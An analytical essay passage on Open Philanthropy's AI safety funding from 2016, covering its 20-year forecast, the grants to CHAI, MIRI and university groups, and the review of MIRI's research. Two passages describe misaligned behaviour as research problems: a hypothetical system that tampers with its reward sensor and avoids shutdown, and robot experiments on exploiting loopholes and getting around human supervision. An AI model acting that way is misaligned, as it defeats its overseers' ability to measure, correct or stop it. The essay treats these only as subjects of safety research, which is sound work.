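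He relied more on Dario Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and Chris Olah, another young machine-learning researcher. With three others, they listed the kinds of reasoning that people could do and AI could not, and discussed how researchers might close each gap. It was not clear that the list was very long, and improvements in deep learning seemed able to address many of the items. Together, the group's views suggested a chance of at least 10%.

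Recent progress in AI supported making AI risk a priority. In a leading image-recognition contest, the best system's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below the 5.1% of a trained person. Karnofsky thought that deep learning plus one to three more advances of similar scope might be enough for transformative AI.

Breaking the question into parts was better than asking for a date. But the group had not published its list, so outsiders could not check the reasoning, and Karnofsky admitted he could not expect to convince them. His worry about survey respondents also applied to his advisers, who had chosen careers in AI and whom he described as close friends.

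### Neglectedness and tractability

The case that the field was neglected was simpler. The few existing safety organizations had little contact with mainstream machine learning. Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI, a new non-profit AI company, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder of similar size. He acknowledged that the well-funded AI companies might eventually do all the necessary research themselves, which would make Open Philanthropy's work unnecessary.

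His biggest reservation had long been that the problem might not be tractable. Transformative AI might be more than a century away, and by then the methods might have changed so much that research done in 2016 would be useless. The 20-year forecast weakened this objection. If transformative AI came soon, it would probably resemble existing systems, so early research was most likely to be useful in the scenario that left the least time to prepare.

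Karnofsky had also learned of problems that researchers could start working on immediately. One was how to design systems that pursue the intended goal instead of the signal that represents it. DeepMind had built a system that learned to play Atari games by maximizing its score. A more capable system acting in the real world could get the maximum score by tampering with the sensor that reports it, and then avoiding shutdown. It might not discover this strategy until after it had passed its safety tests.

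Karnofsky also valued early research as a way to build the field. This makes the case for tractability hard to refute, because almost any grant to a capable researcher adds to the field. Dewey wanted to address this by tracking the field's growth, explaining in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017) that nobody can rerun the long-term future to see which grants helped, but a funder can at least measure whether a field is getting larger and better. After a year in the job, he thought the cause was still highly neglected and more tractable than it had seemed, since AI researchers had taken to the problems more readily than he expected.

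### How Open Philanthropy judged technical work

Dewey had worked at FHI and FLI and had been a research associate at MIRI, so he knew the existing safety groups well. Open Philanthropy depended on its advisers for technical judgments. In 2015 GiveWell listed five areas that Amodei and Steinhardt considered promising. Some, such as judging uncertainty, were topics that Open Philanthropy had welcomed among FLI's winners. Others included learning values from people and designing better user interfaces. All five concerned machine learning, and none required the mathematical logic that MIRI used.

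Paul Christiano's influence came at least partly through his writing. Karnofsky included problems from Christiano's blog posts among the technical challenges worth funding. Dewey was especially optimistic about Christiano's idea of "act-based" agents, and thought it was behind much of the new research on learning from human feedback.

Karnofsky wanted experts to make the technical decisions. He wrote that Open Philanthropy would not have joined FLI's round if its own nontechnical staff had been choosing the winners. In early 2016, Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers it did not know well to discuss its plans, making a particular effort to find skeptics. By the time Karnofsky published his case, 25 had done so, about three-quarters of them tenure-track academics or senior researchers at companies.

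Open Philanthropy met fewer strong skeptics than it had expected, and most of those who had views were broadly supportive. This is modest evidence, because most of the people it spoke to had not spent much time on the subject, the conversations were confidential, and several prominent researchers it thought might be highly skeptical declined to talk. Karnofsky treated the results as a slight point in the plan's favor.

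### Harmful regulation and a small social circle

Karnofsky thought it would be easy to do harm in this area. Publicity about AI risk had already led to exaggerated press coverage, which could bring premature regulation. Such regulation might slow useful technology or drive research abroad, and could turn AI researchers against anyone who raised the subject. People paid to study misuse would also have a reason to draw attention to it.

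He answered that governments might regulate too early whatever Open Philanthropy did, and that careful analysis would help them see when regulation was unnecessary. GiveWell had written in 2015 that technical research was particularly unlikely to encourage regulation, since people might see less need for it if computer scientists were already working on the risks. These were guesses, but they gave Open Philanthropy a reason to start with technical research and to be careful about publicity.

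Reliance on a small social circle was the more serious problem. The same few advisers had shaped both the forecast and Open Philanthropy's view of which research was useful, so a bias they shared would have affected both. Karnofsky also shared a house with Beckstead, who had come from FHI. Karnofsky called his changing social circle a relatively minor influence. He recognized the danger of an "echo chamber", but thought it would be a mistake to discard the most detailed discussions he had access to just because they were with friends. That is a fair reason to use their advice, but the 25 outside conversations were too brief to be an independent check on the 10% forecast.

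Open Philanthropy had planned to review the decision after about a year. In *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, Karnofsky kept AI as a priority after about $11 million in grants, though he could not yet point to any tangible impact.

### The forecast after ten years

Open Philanthropy later restated the forecast as a chance of at least 10% by 2036, which is still about ten years away as of late 2026. AI systems now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies.

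AI still falls short of Karnofsky's detailed definition. It does a growing share of research, but people still direct much of that work, and nothing AI has invented has yet changed the world as the steam engine did. Much of the world's work is physical, such as farming, building and nursing, and AI cannot yet do most of it at a cost similar to that of human workers. AI is closer to meeting the alternative test, which is to do the work that earns half the world's wages, because office work pays better. But people still supervise a lot of the office work that AI does. AI has also become important in surveillance and war, but it has not caused a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution.

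The forecast has not failed, since it allowed up to a 90% chance that transformative AI would not arrive by 2036. But progress since 2016 has been so fast that even 10% now looks far too low for the remaining ten years. If the only news had been that the first ten years passed without transformative AI, the chance for the remaining ten would be about 5%, assuming the original 10% was spread evenly over the 20 years. Karnofsky's caution about the timing has also held up better than the view he quoted from the AI researcher Andrew Ng. Ng thought AI might not "turn evil" for hundreds or thousands of years and compared working on the problem to combating overpopulation on Mars.

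His reasoning about methods has also held up well. Today's systems still use deep learning, and a single language model can write, program and prove theorems, though many people had expected each ability to need its own specialized algorithm. Early safety research on neural networks was therefore less likely to become obsolete than he had once feared.

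## University research: the Berkeley center and the grants of 2017

In August 2016, Open Philanthropy gave $5,555,550 to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley under Stuart Russell. The five-year grant was more than four-fifths of the total FLI had recommended for its 37 projects. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave another $5.2 million to machine-learning groups at Stanford, Berkeley and Montreal, and in 2018 it began to support doctoral students directly. It found most of the professors through conversations, without a public call for proposals.

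### The plan for a center

Russell's partners at Berkeley were the computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths. Four more partners were professors at Cornell and Michigan, including Bart Selman and Michael Wellman, who both had FLI grants.

The group planned to extend inverse reinforcement learning to sources such as text and video. It also wanted to study goals that contain words nobody can define completely, such as "health" and "death". For example, a hospital system meant to keep patients alive needs a rule for someone whose heart is beating but whose brain has stopped working. Other possible topics were the values of people who are inconsistent, trade-offs between different people's wishes, and whether values stay stable over the long term.

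Open Philanthropy made the grant mainly for field-building. It expected a center to make it easier for researchers to learn about safety and perhaps move into it, and to let those already in the field spend more time on it. It also hoped a well-funded center at a major university would establish the subject as part of machine learning. Open Philanthropy knew of no other mainstream academic of Russell's seniority who was as focused on the risks it was concerned about.

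Open Philanthropy also cited its ongoing study of how philanthropists had built new fields. Its impression was that successful efforts very often included new academic centers. This is weak evidence because it leaves out the failed efforts. If those included new centers just as often, the centers may have made no difference.

Russell estimated that a fully funded center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. He already had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation. Even if all the DARPA money had arrived in one year, these grants would have provided only about $540,000 that year, most of which Russell had already committed or would soon commit. He had also applied to the NSF for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but Open Philanthropy decided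 not to wait for the result.

Open Philanthropy understood that Russell would not announce such a center without substantial new money, and it knew of no other likely donor. The center therefore probably depended on the grant, but not all of the research did, since Russell's group had already written its paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

### A forecast with even odds

When it approved the grant, Open Philanthropy recorded a 50% chance that two years later CHAI would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation in the field, according to at least one of Open Philanthropy's relevant technical advisers.

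Both conditions had to hold, so each must have had a probability of at least 50%. If they were independent and equally likely, each would have had a probability of about 71%, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. But the condition about reputation looks much easier to meet, since one favorable adviser was enough, so most of the doubt was probably about spending.

CHAI spent about $1.45 million in 2018 and $2 million in 2019. It seems to have reached the target about a year late, so the forecast was most likely false. Yearly totals can't quite settle this, because CHAI could have been spending at a higher rate by August 2018 than its average for the year.

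Open Philanthropy has not made public how it scored the forecast. Prieto (2022) explains in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* that staff mark their own predictions true, false or "not assessed", usually when a grant comes up for renewal. By March 2022 they had made 2,850 predictions and marked 743 of them true or false. Prieto gives results for the organization as a whole but not for CHAI.

Readers would learn little from the score anyway. Open Philanthropy uses the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. Open Philanthropy's average was 0.217, only slightly better than giving every prediction even odds. Events its staff had called at least 90% likely happened only a little more than half the time, although there were just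 eight such predictions.

The forecast is more useful as a record of what Open Philanthropy expected. The funder gave CHAI only an even chance of exceeding $2 million a year, far below the $7 million Russell hoped to reach eventually.

### Slow hiring, then growth

CHAI hired slowly. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, Rosie Campbell joined as assistant director in October 2017, 14 months after the launch. Andrew Critch, who had taken leave from MIRI to help set up the center, became its first research scientist in March 2018.

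The Berkeley center held its first annual workshop in May 2017. In April 2018 one of its doctoral students, Rohin Shah, turned a series of internal emails into the *Alignment Newsletter*, a public weekly summary of new research. The newsletter covered the whole field, so it was useful to many people outside Berkeley.

In November 2019 Open Philanthropy gave CHAI another $200,000 over two years for students and postdoctoral researchers. It also supported CHAI through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a separate non-profit. After grants to BERI in July 2017 and January 2019, Open Philanthropy gave it $705,000 for two more years of help to CHAI and one year of support for machine-learning researchers BERI had hired. This suggests that some tasks were easier to do outside the university, even though CHAI was based there.

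Funding does not seem to have limited CHAI. It budgeted about $3 million for 2019 but spent only $2 million, and it ended the year with about $4.65 million in cash and pledges. It planned to spend $2.15 million in 2020. Open Philanthropy nevertheless more than doubled its annual support, from $1.1 million under the first grant to about $2.4 million, because it wanted CHAI to expand its research and its training of students. The renewal, which Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) dates to January 2021, was for $11,955,246 over five years, including an adjustment in April 2024.

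Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a recommendation to donors from around the time of the renewal, lists nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, about 25 doctoral students and five staff at the center. CHAI also took about seven interns a year, some of whom had technical jobs and wanted to move into safety. Its workshop drew 85 people in 2019, at a cost of about $1,000 each, and 150 when it moved online in 2020.

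These numbers overstate what the grant added, because many of the professors and students would have been at the same universities without CHAI. Founders Pledge's praise was not an independent check, because Founders Pledge relied on Open Philanthropy's research and had received unrelated grants from it. Founders Pledge also credited CHAI with proving that machines built on the cooperative game are "necessarily deferential to humans". That claim is too strong, because deference in the game depends on the person's judgment.

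### Where CHAI's people went

The later careers of its students and researchers are probably the best evidence of the center's value. In July 2020 CHAI (2020) announced jobs for three of its doctoral students. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the lead author of the paper on the cooperative game, was to become an assistant professor at MIT, and Jaime Fernández Fisac had become one at Princeton. Shah went to DeepMind as a research scientist.

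CHAI (2021) listed five departures, including Hadfield-Menell's. Karthika Mohan, a postdoctoral researcher, became an assistant professor at Oregon State University. Thanard Kurutach joined Cruise, a self-driving car company, as an engineer. Cody Wild went to Google Research, and Steven Wang began a master's degree in Zurich.

Of these seven people, three became professors, three went to companies and one continued studying. Professors matter most for field-building because they train students. But a center is likely to announce its best placements, and a job title doesn't show whether someone still works on safety. Kurutach's thesis, for example, was called *Learning, Planning, and Acting with Models*, which could describe ordinary research on making AI more capable.

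### CHAI after the renewal

CHAI's interests had widened by spring 2022, when its progress report mentioned autonomous weapons, employment and public health among the risks the center advised on (CHAI, 2022). *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) still described CHAI's focus as technical AI safety. CHAI remained part of the Berkeley AI Research Lab and received its money as gifts from independent donors.

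CHAI's *Our People* page still lists Selman, along with Emma Pierson, a Berkeley computer scientist who was not among the founders and who advertised for doctoral students to start in fall 2025. The five-year renewal ended around the beginning of 2026. The sponsors CHAI names include Open Philanthropy, FLI and the Leverhulme Trust, all three of which were already funding Russell's work in 2016.

Open Philanthropy has also funded individual laboratories at Berkeley. In 2019 it gave $1,111,000 over three years to a group under Jacob Steinhardt, its former technical adviser, who had become a professor there. In February 2025 it gave $775,000 to Dragan's laboratory, which studies AI that works with and around people (Open Philanthropy, *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab*, 2025).

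### Three machine-learning groups

The university grants of 2017 went to people who could address the weakness in deep learning that Open Philanthropy had noticed among FLI's winners.

| Recipients | Total | Average per year | Share for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percy Liang, Stanford | $1,337,600 | $334,400 | Liang and three students |
| Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, Berkeley | $1,450,016 | $362,504 | both professors and four students |
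| Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, Montreal | $2,400,000 | $600,000 | groups at two universities |

All three grants ran for four years. Together they averaged about $1.3 million a year, roughly what FLI's round had provided for 24 computer science projects.

Open Philanthropy first gave Liang a $25,000 planning grant in March 2017 so that he could spend time discussing a proposal for a larger one. FLI's finalists had written their long proposals unpaid, whereas this grant paid for the planning time of a researcher Open Philanthropy particularly wanted.

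Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* (2017) lists four possible research topics. Three were close to Liang's earlier work: resistance to adversarial attacks, checking that a learning system's software does what it should, and systems that detect when they are uncertain. The fourth was using language to tell a system its goals, in a dialogue where the instructions may be incomplete. Liang expected to spend about 20% of his research time on the project.

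Two technical advisers, whom Open Philanthropy did not name, reviewed the plan and recommended the grant, though they disagreed with Liang and with each other about the value of some parts. Steinhardt, who advised Open Philanthropy at the time, had written papers with Liang. Open Philanthropy chose to leave the agenda open and continue the discussion, partly because Daniel Dewey, its program officer, had once doubted a line of research until Liang persuaded him that it was likely to be useful.

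A month earlier, Open Philanthropy had expressed concern about FLI grantees who relabeled existing work as safety research, which an open agenda makes easier. Open Philanthropy's safeguards were a detailed update about every six months and a renewal decision after four years that would depend partly on how many students had entered the field. It was evidently satisfied, and in 2021 it gave Liang another $1.5 million over three years, but it did not publish a count of the students.

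Levine and Dragan's project was the most specific of the three. Levine and Dragan, in *An Empirical Exploration of AI Safety*, argued that the number of ways to misread a simple goal may grow exponentially as a robot's surroundings become more complex. If so, many failures will never appear in a simple test, and researchers have to look for them with real robots that keep learning. They planned several kinds of experiment:

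- They would set tasks with an obvious loophole. A robot that has to deliver a container of liquid, for instance, could make the job easier by emptying it first.
- They would stop a robot, or guide it by hand, and watch whether it learned over time to get around the person.
- They would ask people with no training to supervise a robot, and record the words, gestures and physical corrections they used.

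They also wanted to study how a robot's own choices distort what it learns. In one of Levine's earlier experiments, a robot practicing how to pick up objects found a good way to grasp rubber erasers early on, and then chose them overwhelmingly. A robot that chooses its own practice can end up with a lot of data on whatever it did well at first and little on anything else.

According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* (2017), the award came in October. Each professor would spend about 20% of their time on the project, and Open Philanthropy left them free to change its focus. The proposal made a good case for experiments, since most earlier writing about machines that evade supervision was theoretical. Its weakness was that a laboratory robot might be too limited to discover the strategies that matter. Levine and Dragan partly answered this by saying their methods could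 apply to future systems even if the findings did not.

### Bengio's laboratory in Montreal

The largest of the 2017 grants went to the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (MILA), a leading center of deep learning. Open Philanthropy (2017) gave $1.6 million to Bengio and his colleagues at the Université de Montréal and $800,000 to Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill University. Its main argument was that many of the most talented machine learning researchers spent time in Bengio's laboratory before moving to other universities or companies, so an interest in safety there could spread widely.

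Open Philanthropy thought MILA was already fairly well funded and had limited use for more money. It asked the professors how much they could spend productively on safety each year and gave them the full amount, $400,000 for Bengio's group and $200,000 for the other two. A well-funded laboratory can use such a grant to pay students it would have supported anyway. In that case, the benefit depends on whether the grant changes what the students work on, and Open Philanthropy left that choice largely to them.

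Open Philanthropy also gave Bengio unusual latitude in his research. Some of its advisers had reservations about his plan, but it said it would probably refuse to renew the grant only if he spent $800,000 or more of his $1.6 million on directions it did not find promising. Those terms make sense if the aim is to interest a famous laboratory in safety, but they are a poor way to get particular results. Open Philanthropy later gave the institute another $2 million over two years for safety research.

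### The fellowship for doctoral students

Open Philanthropy's fellowship funded students without tying the money to a professor's project. Open Philanthropy wanted the fellows to decide for themselves which research was most valuable, and planned to bring them together once or twice a year. One of the first fellows was Aditi Raghunathan, a student of Liang's who wanted to make machine-learning systems provably reliable.

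The fellowship was much more competitive than FLI's grants. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* (2018) reports seven fellows from more than 180 applicants, at a cost of about $1,135,000 over five years. In 2019 Open Philanthropy chose eight from more than 175, and in 2020 it chose ten from more than 380, according to Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2020 Class* (2020). Applications more than doubled in that year, though a generous fellowship attracts students who need money as well as those who care about the subject.

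The Open Phil AI Fellowship offered a stipend of $40,000 a year, plus tuition and fees, for up to five years (Bergal 2021). Students who already had funding could also apply. The fellowship probably did not decide whether these students, or others strong enough to win, finished a doctorate, but it may have given them more freedom to choose a topic. A student who depends on a professor's grant often has to work on what the grant pays for. The fellowship's gatherings also put students in touch with others who shared their interests.

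Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* (2022) records that eleven more students won places that year, the latest class on its list. The five classes from 2018 to 2022 together cost about $8.6 million, more than the grant that launched CHAI.

### Five-year money and one-year instalments

Long grants are useful mainly because they match the length of a doctorate, which in the United States usually takes five years or more. Open Philanthropy estimated that a graduate student cost over $60,000 a year, which comes to more than $300,000 over five years. FLI's largest project grant, Russell's $342,727, left about $291,000 after overhead, too little to support one student from start to finish. FLI also formally renewed its grants a year at a time, whereas a professor with CHAI's first grant could promise a new student funding for most or all of a degree.

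Yearly instalments make it easier for a funder to stop paying. Suppose a funder sees a 30% chance that a center will disappoint, and expects to know within two years whether it has. Three-fifths of CHAI's first grant, about $3.3 million, was for the years after that. A funder bound to pay it would waste about $1 million on average (30% of $3.3 million). Yearly renewal avoids this loss, but it may also deter the people who would have made the center succeed. For a new field that badly needed students, the longer commitment was probably worth the expected loss. The four-year grants of 2017 were a compromise, with regular reviews but no need to reapply every year.

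Instead of funding a center, Open Philanthropy could have spent CHAI's first $5,555,550 on about 42 projects of the median size in FLI's round. But it had already given FLI enough to fund every proposal the panel rated among the strongest, so another 42 from the same pool would have been weaker. The better alternative was more four-year grants to individual professors, which Open Philanthropy was also making by the end of 2017.

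A center also concentrates a field on its founder's ideas. CHAI's central idea was that a machine should be uncertain about what people want and learn it from them. But training from human feedback, the most widely used method for learning what people want, was developed mainly at AI companies. A funder who backed many unrelated groups would have depended less on one professor's judgment. CHAI's researchers also studied other subjects, including how to interpret AI systems and how existing methods fail, which reduces this dependence but doesn't remove it.

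The reliance on a single donor was harder to avoid. EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* put Open Philanthropy's support at over $17.1 million by June 2022, compared with less than $1 million from two other funders together. Even counting the $1.84 million Russell had from FLI and Leverhulme in 2016, Open Philanthropy's share was about 86%. If Open Philanthropy had lost interest and stopped giving, CHAI would have had to shrink or quickly find another major donor. Small project grants carry less of this risk, because a professor with several funders can lose one and keep the laboratory open.

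Centers depend on their universities too, as FHI's closure at Oxford showed. CHAI had some protection because its leaders were permanent professors who could continue their research without the center, and because BERI could hire people on its behalf.

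## The 2016 review of MIRI and the grant made despite it

Open Philanthropy could judge university professors partly by their publications and their reputation among other researchers. MIRI was harder to judge because it worked outside universities on problems that few academics studied. Open Philanthropy therefore ran an unusually thorough review of MIRI's agent foundations research, which is mathematical work on how an ideal reasoning agent should handle logic, self-reference and changes to itself. The reviews were mostly unfavorable, but in August 2016, the month it launched CHAI, Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2016).

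### How the review worked

MIRI chose results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. The review covered five:

- Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on a theorem prover that reasons about its own logic
- "Inductive Coherence", on giving mathematical statements probabilities that respect the logical connections between them
- "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", on learning from patterns when the right answers take longer and longer to arrive
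- "Optimal Predictors", an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy
- logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up

Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favor newer staff, so that it could see what another new researcher might contribute. It also wanted to avoid older work that might have involved Paul Christiano, who was one of the reviewers. The list differed slightly from MIRI's own top five. Soares (2016) explains in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* that he had counted the second and third papers as one result. His fifth choice was a paper on game theory that he expected to impress outsiders more, but the review did not include it.

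Four technical advisers took part: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them read each of the four written works. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student. It assigned two outside reviewers to each paper except the one on the theorem prover, which had only one because few people knew the subject. That makes seven reviews for eight recruits, and Open Philanthropy does not explain the difference. No outsider reviewed logical induction, because MIRI had asked for secrecy. MIRI presented it to Daniel Dewey and Christiano, who each wrote a review.

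Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's research might make AI safer. He then met with Nick Beckstead, Holden Karnofsky and the advisers for a day to compare impressions.

The outside academics judged whether the work was sound, new and difficult. The advisers also judged whether it would reduce the risks from AI. This division was sensible because a logician can check a proof without having a view on those risks.

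### What the reviewers found

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, and that MIRI's agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. It called the second conclusion particularly tentative. Most reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. The advisers thought a supervised student would have done substantially more.

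If a graduate student costs about $60,000 a year, one to three years of such work would cost $60,000 to $180,000. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015, a rate of about $2.5 million per 18 months. The comparison is too harsh, because MIRI's spending also covered research outside the review and the running of the organization. But the gap is wide enough to help explain why Open Philanthropy hesitated to pay for rapid growth.

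The theorem-prover paper was the exception. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people had the background to begin such a project. The reviewer's main criticism was that nobody had yet tried the method on a program that updates itself. One adviser considered the paper about as promising as other safety research, including the proposals to FLI. The other found it impressive but "less promising than usual" for safety, because AI systems would probably rely more on rules of thumb than on proofs.

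"Inductive Coherence" did less well. Its algorithm's running time is doubly exponential, growing roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is about 4 billion steps when n is 5 and 18 billion billion when n is 6. The paper's guarantees also apply only in the long run. An adviser pointed out that a system could meet them and still be certain of something it had not proved, as long as it would correct itself with more computing time. Soares replied that the existing theories of ideal induction could not run on any computer, so even an impractically slow algorithm was progress.

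The paper on delays got the worst reviews. One reviewer found gaps in its main proof, and MIRI then published clarifications to fill them. Another thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in "a day or two". The reviewer who found the gaps thought an expert would need a couple of weeks to do this, and a month or two to write a correct proof. These estimates differ enough to suggest that the comparison with a graduate student was also very rough.

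The same paper shows how a reviewer can miss the point of unfamiliar work. Suppose a system must make predictions in batches of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Every answer in a batch depends on a single toss of a fair coin, and the system receives the result only when the batch ends. The best forecast is always a 50% chance of heads. But if the latest toss was heads, a forecaster who always says "heads" has been right at least 1,000 times out of 1,111. A standard method that weights forecasters by their past accuracy will then follow this one for the next 10,000 predictions, all of which depend on one new toss.

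A reviewer asked why MIRI had not used the standard method. Soares answered that the paper included an example of this kind to show why the method fails. MIRI's algorithm avoids this failure by comparing forecasters on predictions spaced far enough apart that each result is known before the next prediction is made.

Most importantly, the advisers strongly agreed that agent foundations research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy did not thoroughly review MIRI's newer agenda on machine learning, which had hardly begun.

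### Did MIRI predict the reviews?

Before the reviews came in, Beckstead asked Soares to predict them. For each paper, Soares gave the chance that an outside reviewer would call it "bad", "meh" or "good".

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | Outside reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem prover | 25% | 65% | 10% | One, very favorable |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two, neither impressed |
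| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two, both critical |
| "Optimal Predictors" | 40% | 35% | 25% | Mixed, not public |

These figures give an expected total of 0.66 "good" verdicts across the five public outside reviews (0.10 + 2 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.08), and one review was good. Soares was about right overall, but the good review went to a paper he had given only a 10% chance of getting one. He had also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws, and one reviewer did.

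MIRI also predicted, more broadly, that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had time for much longer discussions. If that was exactly right, their lack of enthusiasm was not evidence of how much progress MIRI had made.

It was probably only partly right. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 50% chance that MIRI has made substantial progress, and that reviewers will be unimpressed 80% of the time if it has and 95% of the time if it hasn't. An unfavorable review should then lower the donor's estimate to about 46%, and a favorable one should raise it to 80%. On these assumptions, the criticism should have changed Open Philanthropy's mind only slightly, while praise would have justified a large change.

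Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that the ideas that eventually made AI safe would have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." This is a fair reason not to judge research by its difficulty. But useless ideas can also be simple, so his argument gave donors no reason to believe that MIRI's ideas were useful.

The review was more informative about relevance, because the advisers gave reasons that others could assess. Soares thought most of the disagreement came down to two questions. He believed that making smarter-than-human AI safe would be much harder without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and that basic research had a better chance of changing which kind of AI people built first. Reading more of MIRI's papers would not have settled either question.

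### Why Open Philanthropy gave $500,000

Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year, probably for two years. That would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and paid for four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy gave less mainly because it had doubts about MIRI's research. It thought it could argue for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose $500,000 to best express its attitude.

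The sum was about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget of roughly $2 million, and similar to what Open Philanthropy expected to give its stronger academic grantees. It did not mean that MIRI's research alone was as valuable as theirs. Several other considerations supported the grant:

- Open Philanthropy was unsure of its own assessment. Christiano, who had thought about these problems longest of the four advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.
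- MIRI was unlikely to find much money from traditional funders, so its research might not happen without private donors.
- It would add researchers to the field without drawing many away from leading AI laboratories, and its pessimism about standard methods might help others notice problems.
- It had written about value alignment in depth as early as 2001, and had given substantial early support to CFAR and SPARC. The advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that it deserved some money for its early work.
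- Its senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review, and Open Philanthropy expected to ask for more.

These are reasonable grounds for a modest grant. The first two are the strongest, because a funder that backs only research its advisers like will miss anything they misunderstand. Paying for past work is harder to justify by its future effects, although it may encourage others to take up neglected subjects.

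Open Philanthropy also worried that MIRI could harm the field. It thought MIRI's "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic" way of communicating had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of value alignment, or afraid of being associated with it. It was also concerned that almost nobody at MIRI had hands-on experience with machine learning. It named one exception, Jessica Taylor, who had recently joined.

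MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticisms reasonable. But it disagreed that the papers on coherence and delays were unimportant, since together they had led directly to logical induction. One outside reviewer had predicted that the paper on delays would not lead to significant future work, which proved wrong when MIRI published logical induction that September.

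### The renewal in October 2017

Open Philanthropy had said it would probably renew the grant after a year and reassess MIRI in more depth after two. In October 2017, only 14 months after the first award, it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. That was $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the first grant. Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* gives two main reasons for the grant. The first was a very positive review of logical induction by an unnamed machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety. Both the wider field and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers considered this researcher outstanding, and Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's work. The second reason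 was that Open Philanthropy had by then made several other grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

On balance, its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy skeptical of MIRI's research, but it had become more confident that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". Even a small chance of success might justify the cost if the work could be worth a great deal.

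One reviewer's enthusiasm is weaker evidence if the funder has asked many people. If ten researchers each had a 5% chance of praising worthless work, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would praise it. Open Philanthropy did not say how many people it had consulted or explain how the new review answered the objection about deep learning. Praise for a theorem shows that MIRI could do good mathematics, but not that the mathematics applies to neural networks.

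Open Philanthropy had also hoped that MIRI might do better with its machine-learning agenda, but Taylor's departure in 2017 weakened that hope. *MIRI's July 2017 Newsletter* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) reports her departure, a shift in research priorities, and the arrival of four new researchers. It also reports a $1.01 million donation from an investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, twice the size of Open Philanthropy's first grant. MIRI would probably have survived without Open Philanthropy, though it might have grown more slowly.

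In February 2019 Open Philanthropy granted MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019). Its view of the arguments for and against supporting MIRI had changed little. This brought the total of its three grants to $6.9 million.

### From technical research to public argument

MIRI later kept some of its research private, which made it harder for outsiders to judge. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris described working mostly on technical research that was "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI feared that some results could be dangerous if they spread. A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* complained that the secrecy made it hard for the public to decide whether to donate. A funder could still have asked to see the work in confidence, as Dewey and Christiano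 had with logical induction, but a review by outside academics would have been harder to repeat.

MIRI's team was at its largest in 2020, when MIRI spent $7.7 million. In 2021 and 2022 it reconsidered its strategy and scaled back its research ambitions (MIRI 2024). Its spending had fallen to $5.4 million by 2022. It built new teams for communications and for technical governance, which studies how governments could monitor and restrict AI development.

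MIRI (2025) says its main aim since then has been to warn people that the race to build superintelligent AI is heading for disaster. Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025 and reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI's governance team helped draft an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI still supports a small amount of technical alignment research.

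MIRI has changed a lot since 2016. It expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, mostly on governance. It has also started a news and analysis service called AI StopWatch and, in November 2026, launched an advertising campaign against superintelligence.

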